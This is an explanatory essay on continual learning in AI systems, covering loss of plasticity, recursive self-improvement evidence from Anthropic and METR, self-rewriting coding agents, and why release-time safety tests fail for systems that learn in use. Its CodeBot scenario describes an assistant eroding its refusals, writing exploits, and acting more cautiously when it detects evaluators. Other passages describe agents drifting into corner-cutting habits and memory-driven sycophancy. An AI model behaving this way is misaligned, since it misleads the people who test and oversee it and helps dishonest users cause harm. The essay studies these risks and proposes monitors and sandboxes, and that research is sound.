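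A system that learns by updating its weights doesn't have to search a library, but it can gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then repeated this with other pairs, for 2,000 pairs in all. They tested the network on each pair just after training on it, so forgetting could not affect the result. Accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early pairs to 77% on the last, about what a linear model achieves.

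A new network starts with small, random weights and units that respond to many different things. Long training reduces this variety. Some units stop responding to any input, others become near-duplicates of one another, and the weights grow so large that each training step changes them proportionally less.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of the initial variety. It trains the network as usual, but also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

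$$u \leftarrow \eta\, u + (1-\eta)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output, the $w_k$ are the weights on its connections to the next layer, and $\eta$, a number just below 1, makes the score change slowly. If a unit's output stays at 0.1 and its outgoing weights sum to 0.5, its score gradually approaches 0.05, while the score of a unit with an output of 2 and weights that sum to 3 approaches 6. Every so often, the method replaces a very small fraction of the lowest-scoring units. A new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network currently does. The method then protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because its low initial score would otherwise get it replaced at once.

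With this addition, the networks kept learning through thousands of tasks. But it does not solve forgetting, because a unit that matters only for a rarely used skill can have a low score for a long time, and the method may replace it.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and the evidence on language models is indirect. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues updated, described earlier, absorbed new text well, but only over a few updates. Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that a one-billion-weight model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse after instruction training than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They trace this to weights that become more sensitive to any change, which is a different mechanism from units that no longer respond. Neither study covers thousands of successive updates, the point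 at which the loss of learning ability in Dohare's networks became severe.

### Rapid progress with fixed weights

While retained experience produced these modest gains, new models with fixed weights improved very quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7%. Each was a newly trained model, and none needed a history of past games.

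This supports Lambert's view that better models can make a special solution to continual learning unnecessary. The results from Qin and colleagues also support it, since the two agents that did best from scratch did not get higher final scores by drawing on their history. However, the strongest models in SkillsBench still gained 15 to 20 points from human-written skills. Strong models evidently still lack much of the knowledge that specialists have, and practice is one way they might acquire it.

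Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Since the model was the same, the 37-point gap must come from the software around it. A long game produces more text than a model can use well at once, and the software affects what stays in the model's context. The gap is therefore good evidence that how a system handles information during a task can matter as much as a new generation of model.

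Asawa and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning within a single environment. A player can carry lessons from the early levels of a game to its later ones, but neither score measures whether skills accumulate across games, so that playing one makes the next easier. The harnesses may also differ in ways other than memory, and the foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. To measure accumulation, the foundation could run the games as one long series twice, keeping the agent's notes throughout the first run and clearing them between games in the second.

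Many people nevertheless see continual learning as a key missing capability, as Subramani and colleagues write in their 2026 sequence. They surveyed a small group of AI safety researchers about its prospects, but forecasts cannot replace long controlled runs, which are still missing.

### A test long enough to decide

One agent with fixed weights would work through several thousand varied tasks and could store anything. After 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tasks, researchers would make three copies of it and give them the same set of new tasks. The first copy would keep its whole store. The second would have an empty store but get extra computation, equal to the amount used to build and read the full store. The third would have a store of the same size from an agent that had done unrelated work.

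If the copy with its own store pulled further ahead at every checkpoint, including in fields the agent had only recently entered, stored skills would be building on one another, as cumulative learning requires. If its lead stopped growing after the first hundred tasks, the store would be useful but soon complete, like a new employee's knowledge of where the files are. Repeating the test with the next generation of models would show whether the lead survives when the fresh copy starts out more capable.

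## Can accumulated capability speed up its own growth?

Even if a long test showed that stored skills keep making later tasks easier, the agent's growth could slow, hold steady or speed up, depending on how much each gain helps produce the next. Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, counted the ability to learn new skills among the most useful skills a machine could have, because the machine can use what it already knows to learn more, faster. They compare a newborn who has to get to the airport with a child who can already walk and open doors. They also expected limits on time, memory and energy to hold the process back.

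People use the term "self-improvement" for three different feedback loops. In *learning to learn*, what one system has already learned makes it a better learner. In *pooled learning*, many copies of a system work at the same time and each receives what the others have learned. In *AI-assisted research*, a laboratory's current models help its staff build the next one. The first two are forms of cumulative learning. AI-assisted research is not, strictly speaking, because the progress happens from one model to the next, not within a single model. But it has produced the strongest evidence of acceleration so far, and people often cite that evidence as if it came from a single system improving itself.

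### A simple model of growth

Let $C$ be capability, starting at 1, and let $t$ be time. Then suppose

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = C^p$$

The left side is the speed at which capability grows, and $p$ sets how strongly that speed depends on current capability. Each time capability doubles, the speed rises by a factor of $2^p$, which is 1.41 for $p = 0.5$, 2 for $p = 1$ and 2.83 for $p = 1.5$. The solution is $C = e^t$ when $p = 1$, and otherwise

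$$C = \left(1 + (1-p)\,t\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

| | Time 0.25 | Time 1 | Time 1.5 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 1.27 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| $p = 1$ | 1.28 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| $p = 1.5$ | 1.31 | 4.00 | 16.00 | infinite |

Capability feeds its own growth in every row. But with $p = 0.5$, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time and the second takes 1.17, so the percentage growth rate falls. With $p = 1$, every doubling takes 0.69. With $p = 1.5$, the first takes 0.59 and the second 0.41, and the doublings keep getting shorter until capability becomes infinite at time 2. In practice, something outside the equation would run short before then. Evidence that AI helps to build better AI therefore does not by itself show that growth will run away, which would require $p$ to be above 1.

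Several limits would lower $p$. A system that thinks of experiments ten times as fast still has to wait for computers to run them. It may also need results from a hospital or a factory, which take as long as before. If half of a research project consists of such waiting, even instant thinking only doubles the project's speed. As thinking gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the project, so each further gain in capability helps less.

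Measuring $p$ is hard because the curves look similar early on. At time 0.25, the highest and lowest values in the table are only about 3% apart. Other inputs, such as money and computing power, grow at the same time and can produce the same upward curve. The estimate of $p$ also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose an index rises by ten points each time some underlying ability doubles. If the ability grows exponentially, the index rises in a straight line, so a researcher will find $p = 0$ using the index and $p = 1$ using the underlying ability. Percentage scores on a benchmark are even worse measures because they have to level off by 100.

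### Agents that rewrite their own code

AERA's bounded self-improvement leaves its basic learning algorithms fixed. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold, though the language model inside the scaffold stays the same. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, and a language model analyzes a task the parent failed and suggests a change. The parent then edits its own code to make that change. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it still works.

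After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and that version did worse. This is fairly direct evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements. However, the final agent only roughly matched the best open-source agents designed by people, so it may mostly have rediscovered good practice.

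The design assumes that an agent better at coding will also be better at rewriting itself. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), a successor, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so it scores each agent by the results of all its descendants. The growth equation has the same problem, because it uses a single $C$ for both skill at the task and skill at improving.

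Models that edit their own weights show clearer signs of levelling off. In Zhang and Li's five-generation experiment, the best edits in the first four generations raised accuracy on the problems used for selection by 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth generation produced no improvement. The run ended there, although the method allows three failed generations in a row before stopping, so a sixth might have produced another gain. The gains do not suggest acceleration, and they are small enough that chance could have changed their order.

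Researchers could apply Chen, Zhu and Zheng's test to the Darwin Gödel Machine by having its agents from rounds 1, 40 and 80 each improve the same program in a field other than coding. If $p$ is above 1, the gains should grow by a larger factor than the agents' capability did. The test would require a measure of capability with no ceiling, such as the length of the longest project an agent can complete.

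### Pooling what many copies learn

Dwarkesh Patel argues that copying gives AI an advantage no human learner has. A doctor's thirty years of experience stay mostly in that doctor's head, but copies of one model could work in every hospital and combine what they learn. In his June 2025 essay, he wrote that a system able to do this might quickly become superintelligent in practice, even without further progress in algorithms. He expected this ability to arrive gradually, with flawed early versions.

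Pooling would help most with rare lessons. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a certain fault in any week. A single copy would wait about nineteen years on average to meet it. With a thousand copies, the chance that at least one meets it in a given week is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Pooling saves almost no time on a fault that every copy meets in its first week.

More copies make growth faster, but they do not by themselves make it accelerate. If $n$ copies learn $n$ times as much as one, the equation becomes $dC/dt = nC^p$, with the same $p$. The exponent rises only if a more capable system attracts more work. If the number of copies grows in proportion to $C^a$, the exponent becomes $p + a$, which exceeds 1 when, for example, $p = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$. A company whose product improves with use could benefit from this for a while, but the number of possible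 customers is finite, so $a$ would eventually fall towards zero.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing the idea. It modifies the Darwin Gödel Machine, which kept each line of descent separate, so that agents in a group share their experience. Its best agent scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, against 56.7% for the best earlier method of its kind. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the method's developers and covers only coding. SimSkill's shared library and Cursor's retraining on customers' sessions also pool experience, but neither developer has measured how the benefit changes with the number of copies.

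The benefit will probably fall short of $n$ times because many copies will learn the same thing, and copies at two companies may learn opposite rules that are each correct locally. A shared store also sends a bad lesson, or a shift in values, to every copy. To measure the benefit, researchers could have one agent work through a thousand tasks, ten agents with a shared store work through a hundred each, and another ten do the same without sharing. Repeating this with a hundred agents would show how quickly the returns diminish.

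### Models that help to build their successors

The most detailed figures on AI-assisted research come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The share of work Claude led does not directly measure how much research sped up. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone $1/0.74 = 1.35$ times as fast. The true figure could be higher if Claude also sped up the other 74%, and would be lower if Claude led only tasks that were not holding up other work.

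Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It then gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff.

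In conclusions published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the August risk report understated the acceleration.

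The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends partly on models the public has not seen. The estimate was about 1.7 in the documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, and rose when METR added newer models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the newer models include three that finished training between July and October.

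The faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. But Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout, so METR's finding does not mean that AI could have kept up this pace on a fixed supply of chips.

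Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

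### Far more code, somewhat faster research

Anthropic's code output has risen far more than its models' rate of improvement, which suggests that other work is now the bottleneck. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, from the company's share-offering document, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed in September and that daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. METR's highest figure for the pace of progress is a factor of 3.

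In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa analysed an earlier figure from Anthropic, an eightfold rise in code output (METR, 2026). He gives two possible explanations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with the extra code worth little because other work holds researchers up, or it may have sped up coding much less, with the extra code worth a lot. These explanations imply different amounts of help for research as a whole, and the volume of code alone is not enough to determine which is right.

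The figure rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding originally took half of researchers' time, total code output could at most double, unless some of the code went to waste. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them has not worked well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR gives these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey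 that counted a missing answer as a "no".

Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial, in which developers did some tasks without AI, was probably missing the most enthusiastic AI users. Developers expected more from AI than before and were less willing to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them even less likely to take part.

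### The sceptics' reading

In spring 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. In May, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to another widely shared METR measure, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. He argued that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that software is only one kind of work, and that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters. He also pointed out that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was close to the existing trend on a broader index.

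METR's later evidence weakens the argument from the trend, since the acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included. Marcus's point about the kind of task still stands, and METR concedes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The index could also understate it, since Anthropic's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has recently helped to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

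The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez describes, accepts the scores but attributes part of the gain to Mythos's much larger training run, since larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Estimates also depend heavily on which model is taken as the start of the new trend. In Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos in the spring, growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

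The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic left in the public version. METR says the removed evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. This is a reason to give METR's estimate more weight than the public graph would justify, but doing so means trusting METR's judgement.

Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the acceleration would end once it had caught up.

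Anthropic's own position has changed quickly. On 2 November it amended its share-offering document to say that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress (quoted by Mowshowitz), based on internal estimates and expectations about future models. Rodriguez reports that a later filing says the company has now crossed the threshold, based on both its next models and the current pace. Neither statement adds much to METR's evidence. The threshold is a factor of two, and METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data do not show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads "closing the loop" of AI research as the company's core business plan.

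### A single increase or a continuing one

If the index works like the one in the earlier example, rising by equal steps each time an underlying ability doubles, then a feedback loop with $p = 1$ would produce a straight line. A line that keeps getting steeper would suggest $p$ above 1. METR found that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. This could be the start of a continuing acceleration, or a one-time increase in the pace of progress, caused when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

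Rodriguez describes what it would look like if progress kept speeding up: two years of progress in one year, then in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. Growth with $p = 1.5$ follows the same pattern, with each fourfold rise in capability taking half as long as the one before. The whole sequence would take less than two years, however many steps followed. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

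If Anthropic's scores keep rising at about twice the old pace over the next year while its models take over much more of the research, a bottleneck is limiting the benefit of the extra help. If the pace instead doubles again without faster growth in compute, a one-time increase in pace will no longer explain the data.

An experiment could separate AI's contribution more directly. A laboratory could give similar teams the same open research problems and computing budget, with each team using a model from a different year. Staff would probably object less to an older model than to having no AI at all, which would reduce the problem METR had in its trial. Some of the research problems should have no easy automatic check, and outside reviewers should judge the results without knowing which model each team used. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the gain from one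 model to the next was growing or shrinking.

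## Can tests before release predict what a learning system will become?

Before a model is released, the developer's staff and sometimes a government institute test one fixed version of it. They run benchmarks and try to provoke dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and the developer publishes the results in a document called a model card. The results are useful to customers because customers get the version that was tested. A system that learns in use is no longer that version after its first update, no matter how fast its abilities then grow.

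In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk to researchers in the field, Stephanie Chan (2025) points out that much of AI safety work assumes a model will not change after release. Model cards and red-teaming cover only one version, and laws that rely on release-time tests have the same problem. So does reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, because this stage of training is too large and expensive to repeat after every update. Even the filters that monitor a system in use depend on release tests, because developers tune them to the released version's behaviour.

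### A coding assistant after six months

Fazl Barez describes how a release test could go out of date in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). He imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. Three things could then happen over six months:

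- *Capability drift.* Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- *Refusal erosion.* Users object to refusals, mostly for honest reasons, and CodeBot learns that giving in makes them happier.
- *Evaluation detection.* CodeBot comes to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answers them more cautiously than it answers customers.

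All of this can happen without an attacker. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal are honest. If CodeBot gives in every time, it helps five dishonest people, but a measure of user satisfaction counts all 100 cases as successes.

Barez limits his argument to changes in the weights. He notes that someone can delete a harmful document that an assistant retrieves from memory, but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Even so, stored text can make a release test misleading. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that assistants gave sycophantic answers, which agree with the user when they should not, in 19.3% of cases without a memory of the user and in roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with one. A test without the memory would have underestimated the rate by about half.

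### From a snapshot to a path

In May 2026, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, proposed testing the path a system takes as it learns. They write $z_{s,t}$ for the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, which includes its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from the distribution

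$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

Each user's copy of a learning system has its own $z$, so different copies can give different answers to the same question. A test of one copy may therefore not apply to the others. In a frozen system, one test covers every user because $z$ never changes and the answer depends only on $x$.

The state is too large to examine directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile. The profile covers the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse certain requests or tell the truth). The system's behavioural trajectory is how this profile changes over time. A change in one part of the profile can cause unexpected changes in other parts. In one case they cite, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often.

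The profile leaves out particular facts the system has learned, such as a password, and the tools and permissions it has been given. Either can change what the system can do on a given day without changing its general abilities.

### Two copies of one assistant

Suppose an assistant has fixed weights but saves notes and scripts. In January, two copies pass the same test. One goes to a firm that checks its clients' computer security, and the other to a school that needs timetables and a website. By July they differ:

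| What has changed by July | Could the January test have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The school's copy follows the school's naming rules and knows its database | Yes. Testers could give it a similar rulebook and see whether it follows the rules |
| The security firm's copy combines known weaknesses into a working break-in | Partly. Testers could let it practise on simulated security work, but might not learn how far six months would take it |
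| The security firm's copy exploits a weakness that someone discovered in April | Only in general. Testers could check how well it learns from a new report |
| The security firm's copy no longer asks who wants attack code | Only if testers simulated users who object to refusals, with a realistic share of honest ones |
| The school's copy can open the payroll system, because a secretary saved a password in its notes | No. This depended on what the secretary did |

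The January test can reveal abilities that the model already has and could use if given some information. It can also measure how quickly the model learns from a given kind of experience. It cannot reveal what the copies will learn from future events or what their users will teach them.

Some differences between the copies may also have nothing to do with learning. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), an agent with no memory solved 65.4% of a set of web tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 43.3% in all three. Testers would need to run each copy several times before attributing a difference to its experience.

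### Why filtering the training data protects less

Developers can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, from a model's training text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in the sequence by Subramani and colleagues, explains why this may protect much less if the system keeps learning. A frozen model can read a dangerous paper that a user supplies, but can absorb and combine only a limited amount in one session. A learning system could read one paper this week and another next month, and keep what it learned from both.

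A second filter could check what the system reads in use, but a malicious user could present the material one harmless-looking piece at a time. By contrast, when customers submit data to retrain a model through a developer's service today, the developer can inspect the whole dataset at once.

Filtering training data can also make a release test too reassuring. A model may fail to help with a pathogen only because it has never read about it, and knowledge is the easiest thing for a learning system to acquire. Testers could partly correct for this by giving the model the missing material and testing it again, which would show whether it refuses to help when it is able to.

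Filtering would still have some value. The essay suggests that filtering may shape a model's tendencies early in training. If the system stores its lessons as text, a filter can also inspect those lessons, in addition to the material the system read.

### Sandboxes and monitors

Ideally, every copy would be tested after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user, so they propose two tools instead.

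A *trajectory elicitation sandbox* runs many copies of a system through long simulated histories before release. Testers can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. The sandbox pauses learning at regular intervals to measure the profile. For the security firm's copy, the sandbox might simulate months of client work and test the copy's ability to break into computers after each month.

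A *predictive monitor* then learns from those histories. Each training example consists of a system's state, the interactions that followed, and the profile testers then measured. Once trained, the monitor estimates a copy's future profile and how uncertain that estimate is. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar loop, in which a model predicts a system's next behaviour and compares the prediction with what the system does.

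Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, built something like a small sandbox in which agents traded in simulated markets and could update their written skills or memories after each of five episodes. The researchers froze a copy of the stored material before the first episode and after each one, and tested each copy on unseen episodes.

They then checked whether agents kept an earlier skill while learning unrelated ones. An agent that stored nothing did worse on the second test in 23.6% of runs, which reflects chance variation. An agent using a method called SkillOpt did worse in 20.8% of runs, but in its worst tenth of runs it lost an average of 12.7 points, against 7.5 for the agent that stored nothing. A sandbox with only a few runs could easily miss losses like these. Five episodes also cover far less than six months of work, and testers would have to guess what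 that work will be.

### Chaos and separate destinations

A monitor can work only if similar histories lead to similar profiles. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If $\delta_0$ is the initial difference between two copies, then after $n$ sessions it is roughly

$$\delta_n \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda n}$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system. Suppose differences double every ten sessions, so that $\lambda = 0.069$. A difference of 0.1% of the scale then grows to 10% in about 66 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only 33 sessions. This is why better instruments extend weather forecasts by days and not by months.

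Language models show this kind of sensitivity within a single task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two attempts by one model to fix the same software problem. Random word choice was switched off, but tiny differences in computation remained. The attempts matched for 93 tokens, then diverged, and only one succeeded. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also found signs of chaos in models' step-by-step reasoning, but could not reliably estimate the Lyapunov exponent. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has yet measured this exponent for how a language model's text unfolds.

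Two attempts at a task can differ in every sentence and still come from systems with the same abilities and the same tendency to refuse, so these results do not show that behavioural profiles are chaotic. Some evidence points to stability. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from a user's instructions levelled off over a conversation, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that changes in models' manner during long coding sessions often appeared early and did not keep growing. If longer-term learning works the same way, a test after a short period of use could predict much of a system's later behaviour.

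Pacchiardi and colleagues describe another obstacle, which is that a system may have several attractors, or states that its behaviour tends to settle into. For example, an agent that happens to save several notes about cutting corners may retrieve them more often, cut more corners, and save more such notes. Another copy of the agent might settle into careful habits. Even if every sandbox run ends in careful habits, the corner-cutting outcome may still be possible.

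More test runs can put an upper limit on this risk but can't rule it out. If 300 independent runs all end well, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad outcomes is below about 1%. If a million users each had a copy of the system, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 copies that turn out badly. The limit also holds only if the simulated histories resemble real ones, and an attacker will deliberately look for histories unlike those simulated.

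### What repeated testing would cost

Developers could reduce many of these difficulties by testing again, at a cost that depends mainly on how many separate versions exist. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the agent that stored nothing read 31.0 million tokens and wrote 2.9 million. If one safety test used the same amount, it would cost about \$137, assuming a price of \$3 per million tokens read and \$15 per million written.

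The table applies this price to Cursor's five-hour cycle and to two scenarios that Chan suggests. In one, each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model that updates every minute. In the other, half of the world's adults, about three billion people, each have a personal assistant that learns about them.

| Case | Tests per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, tested every five hours | 1,752 | \$240,000 |
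| 500 company models, tested weekly | 26,000 | \$3.6 million |
| 500 company models, tested after every update | 263 million | \$36 billion |
| 3 billion personal assistants, tested monthly | 36 billion | \$4.9 trillion |

Regular automated testing is therefore affordable for a shared model or a few hundred company models. But the estimate leaves out expert red-teamers, who can't repeat their work every five hours. It also leaves out delay. A company model changes sixty times during an hour-long test, so the results describe an earlier version.

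A developer of personal assistants could test a sample of 10,000 each month, which would cost about \$16 million a year. If one assistant in a thousand had become dangerous, each sample would contain about ten dangerous ones. If only one in a million had, the chance of finding any in a given month would be about 1%.

Repeated tests can also lose their value. Chan warns that a system may adapt to evaluations it meets repeatedly, especially if it learns from the results. Lin and colleagues tested a frozen copy and then discarded it, which prevents the system from learning directly from the test. But if developers keep the updates that score well, they will gradually select for good test results, so they would also need new questions.

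Testers could run less demanding checks between full tests. Chan suggests classifiers that monitor a system in use, including small probes that read a model's internal activity. She also suggests checking that the system follows rules that should hold whatever it has learned. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. For CodeBot, testers could make the same dangerous request in several languages and check that it refuses each time. Chan adds that researchers have not yet applied these methods to continual learning, and that the methods are probably not enough.

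### Synthetic memories and small, readable updates

Testers can also give a new system artificial memories, which lets them study the effects of memory without waiting months for real ones to build up. *MemEvoBench* (2026) constructs memories that an agent might have accumulated, and finds that attacks succeed much less often when those memories are removed. *PersistBench* (2026) generates pairs of memories and questions, which people then check for realism.

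Subramani and colleagues' essay cites Alex Mallen's point that the chains of cause and effect in a system's memories are much harder to simulate than the volume of those memories. In the security firm's notes, for example, a decision in June might depend on a mistake in March and a client's complaint in April. Developers might instead collect real memories from volunteers, though by then some people would already be using the system.

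The essay still expresses cautious optimism that tests of the original system will remain useful if updates are bounded (they can change the tested system only by a limited amount) and legible (people can read them). People can check and correct stored text far more easily than weights, and deleting it restores the tested system. This is a good reason to treat a coding agent with a short instruction file differently from CodeBot.

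However, a limit on the size of an update does not necessarily limit its effect. One saved sentence, such as "the user is authorised to approve all payments", could change a system's behaviour more than a thousand pages of formatting rules. Barez suggests requiring a new test when a system moves too far from its evaluated state. For that rule to work, developers would have to measure distance in behaviour, which would take much of the same work as testing.

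### How good are the forecasts?

Nobody appears to have published a study that forecast an agent's behaviour months ahead from its first weeks of use and then checked the forecast. Existing studies make easier predictions. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models to show one trait more strongly and measured how their other traits changed. Training for cooperation, for instance, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

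Forecasts were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if a forecast puts all the changes in the right order and 0 if it does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.35 when forecasting from descriptions of the experiment. Instructing a model to show the trait, without training it, gave 0.58, and training other models in the same way gave 0.71. Running a similar experiment predicted the changes better than reasoning about the experiment did, which supports the case for sandboxes.

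Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* that written descriptions of values barely predicted how training on one value would affect another, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing models' internal activity raised the correlation to 0.45. Forecasts can also misjudge the size of a change even when they get its direction right. In one test in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), the method predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time after training, but it appeared 63.4% of the time.

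*DoppelVet* (2026) is more relevant to learning agents because it assesses whether an agent's proposed change to itself is harmful. Its accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.970 in a simple grid world but only 0.694 on retail tasks with software tools. If the risk scores for harmful and harmless updates follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates would catch about 85% of harmful ones in the grid world but only about 18% in the retail tasks. These results are for single updates, so they don't show how well the method would predict the combined effect of six months of updates.

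A direct test could follow 1,000 copies of an assistant through six months of varied work. Researchers would record a forecast for each copy after the first month, then measure all the copies at the end. Suppose ten became dangerous. Forecasts that caught 95% of the dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 59 in total, few enough for the developer to examine closely. On the same bell-curve assumption, that accuracy requires an AUC of about 0.99. If forecasts were that accurate on kinds of work missing from the monitor's training data, they would largely vindicate Pacchiardi and colleagues' proposal.

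Researchers should also compare the monitor with the simplest forecast, that each copy will behave as it did at release. If this simple forecast proved nearly right for assistants with small, readable updates, release tests would remain largely valid for them. If neither the monitor nor the simple forecast predicted behavior well, developers would have to keep retesting their systems or restrict what they can learn.

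## Does safe behaviour survive accumulated experience?

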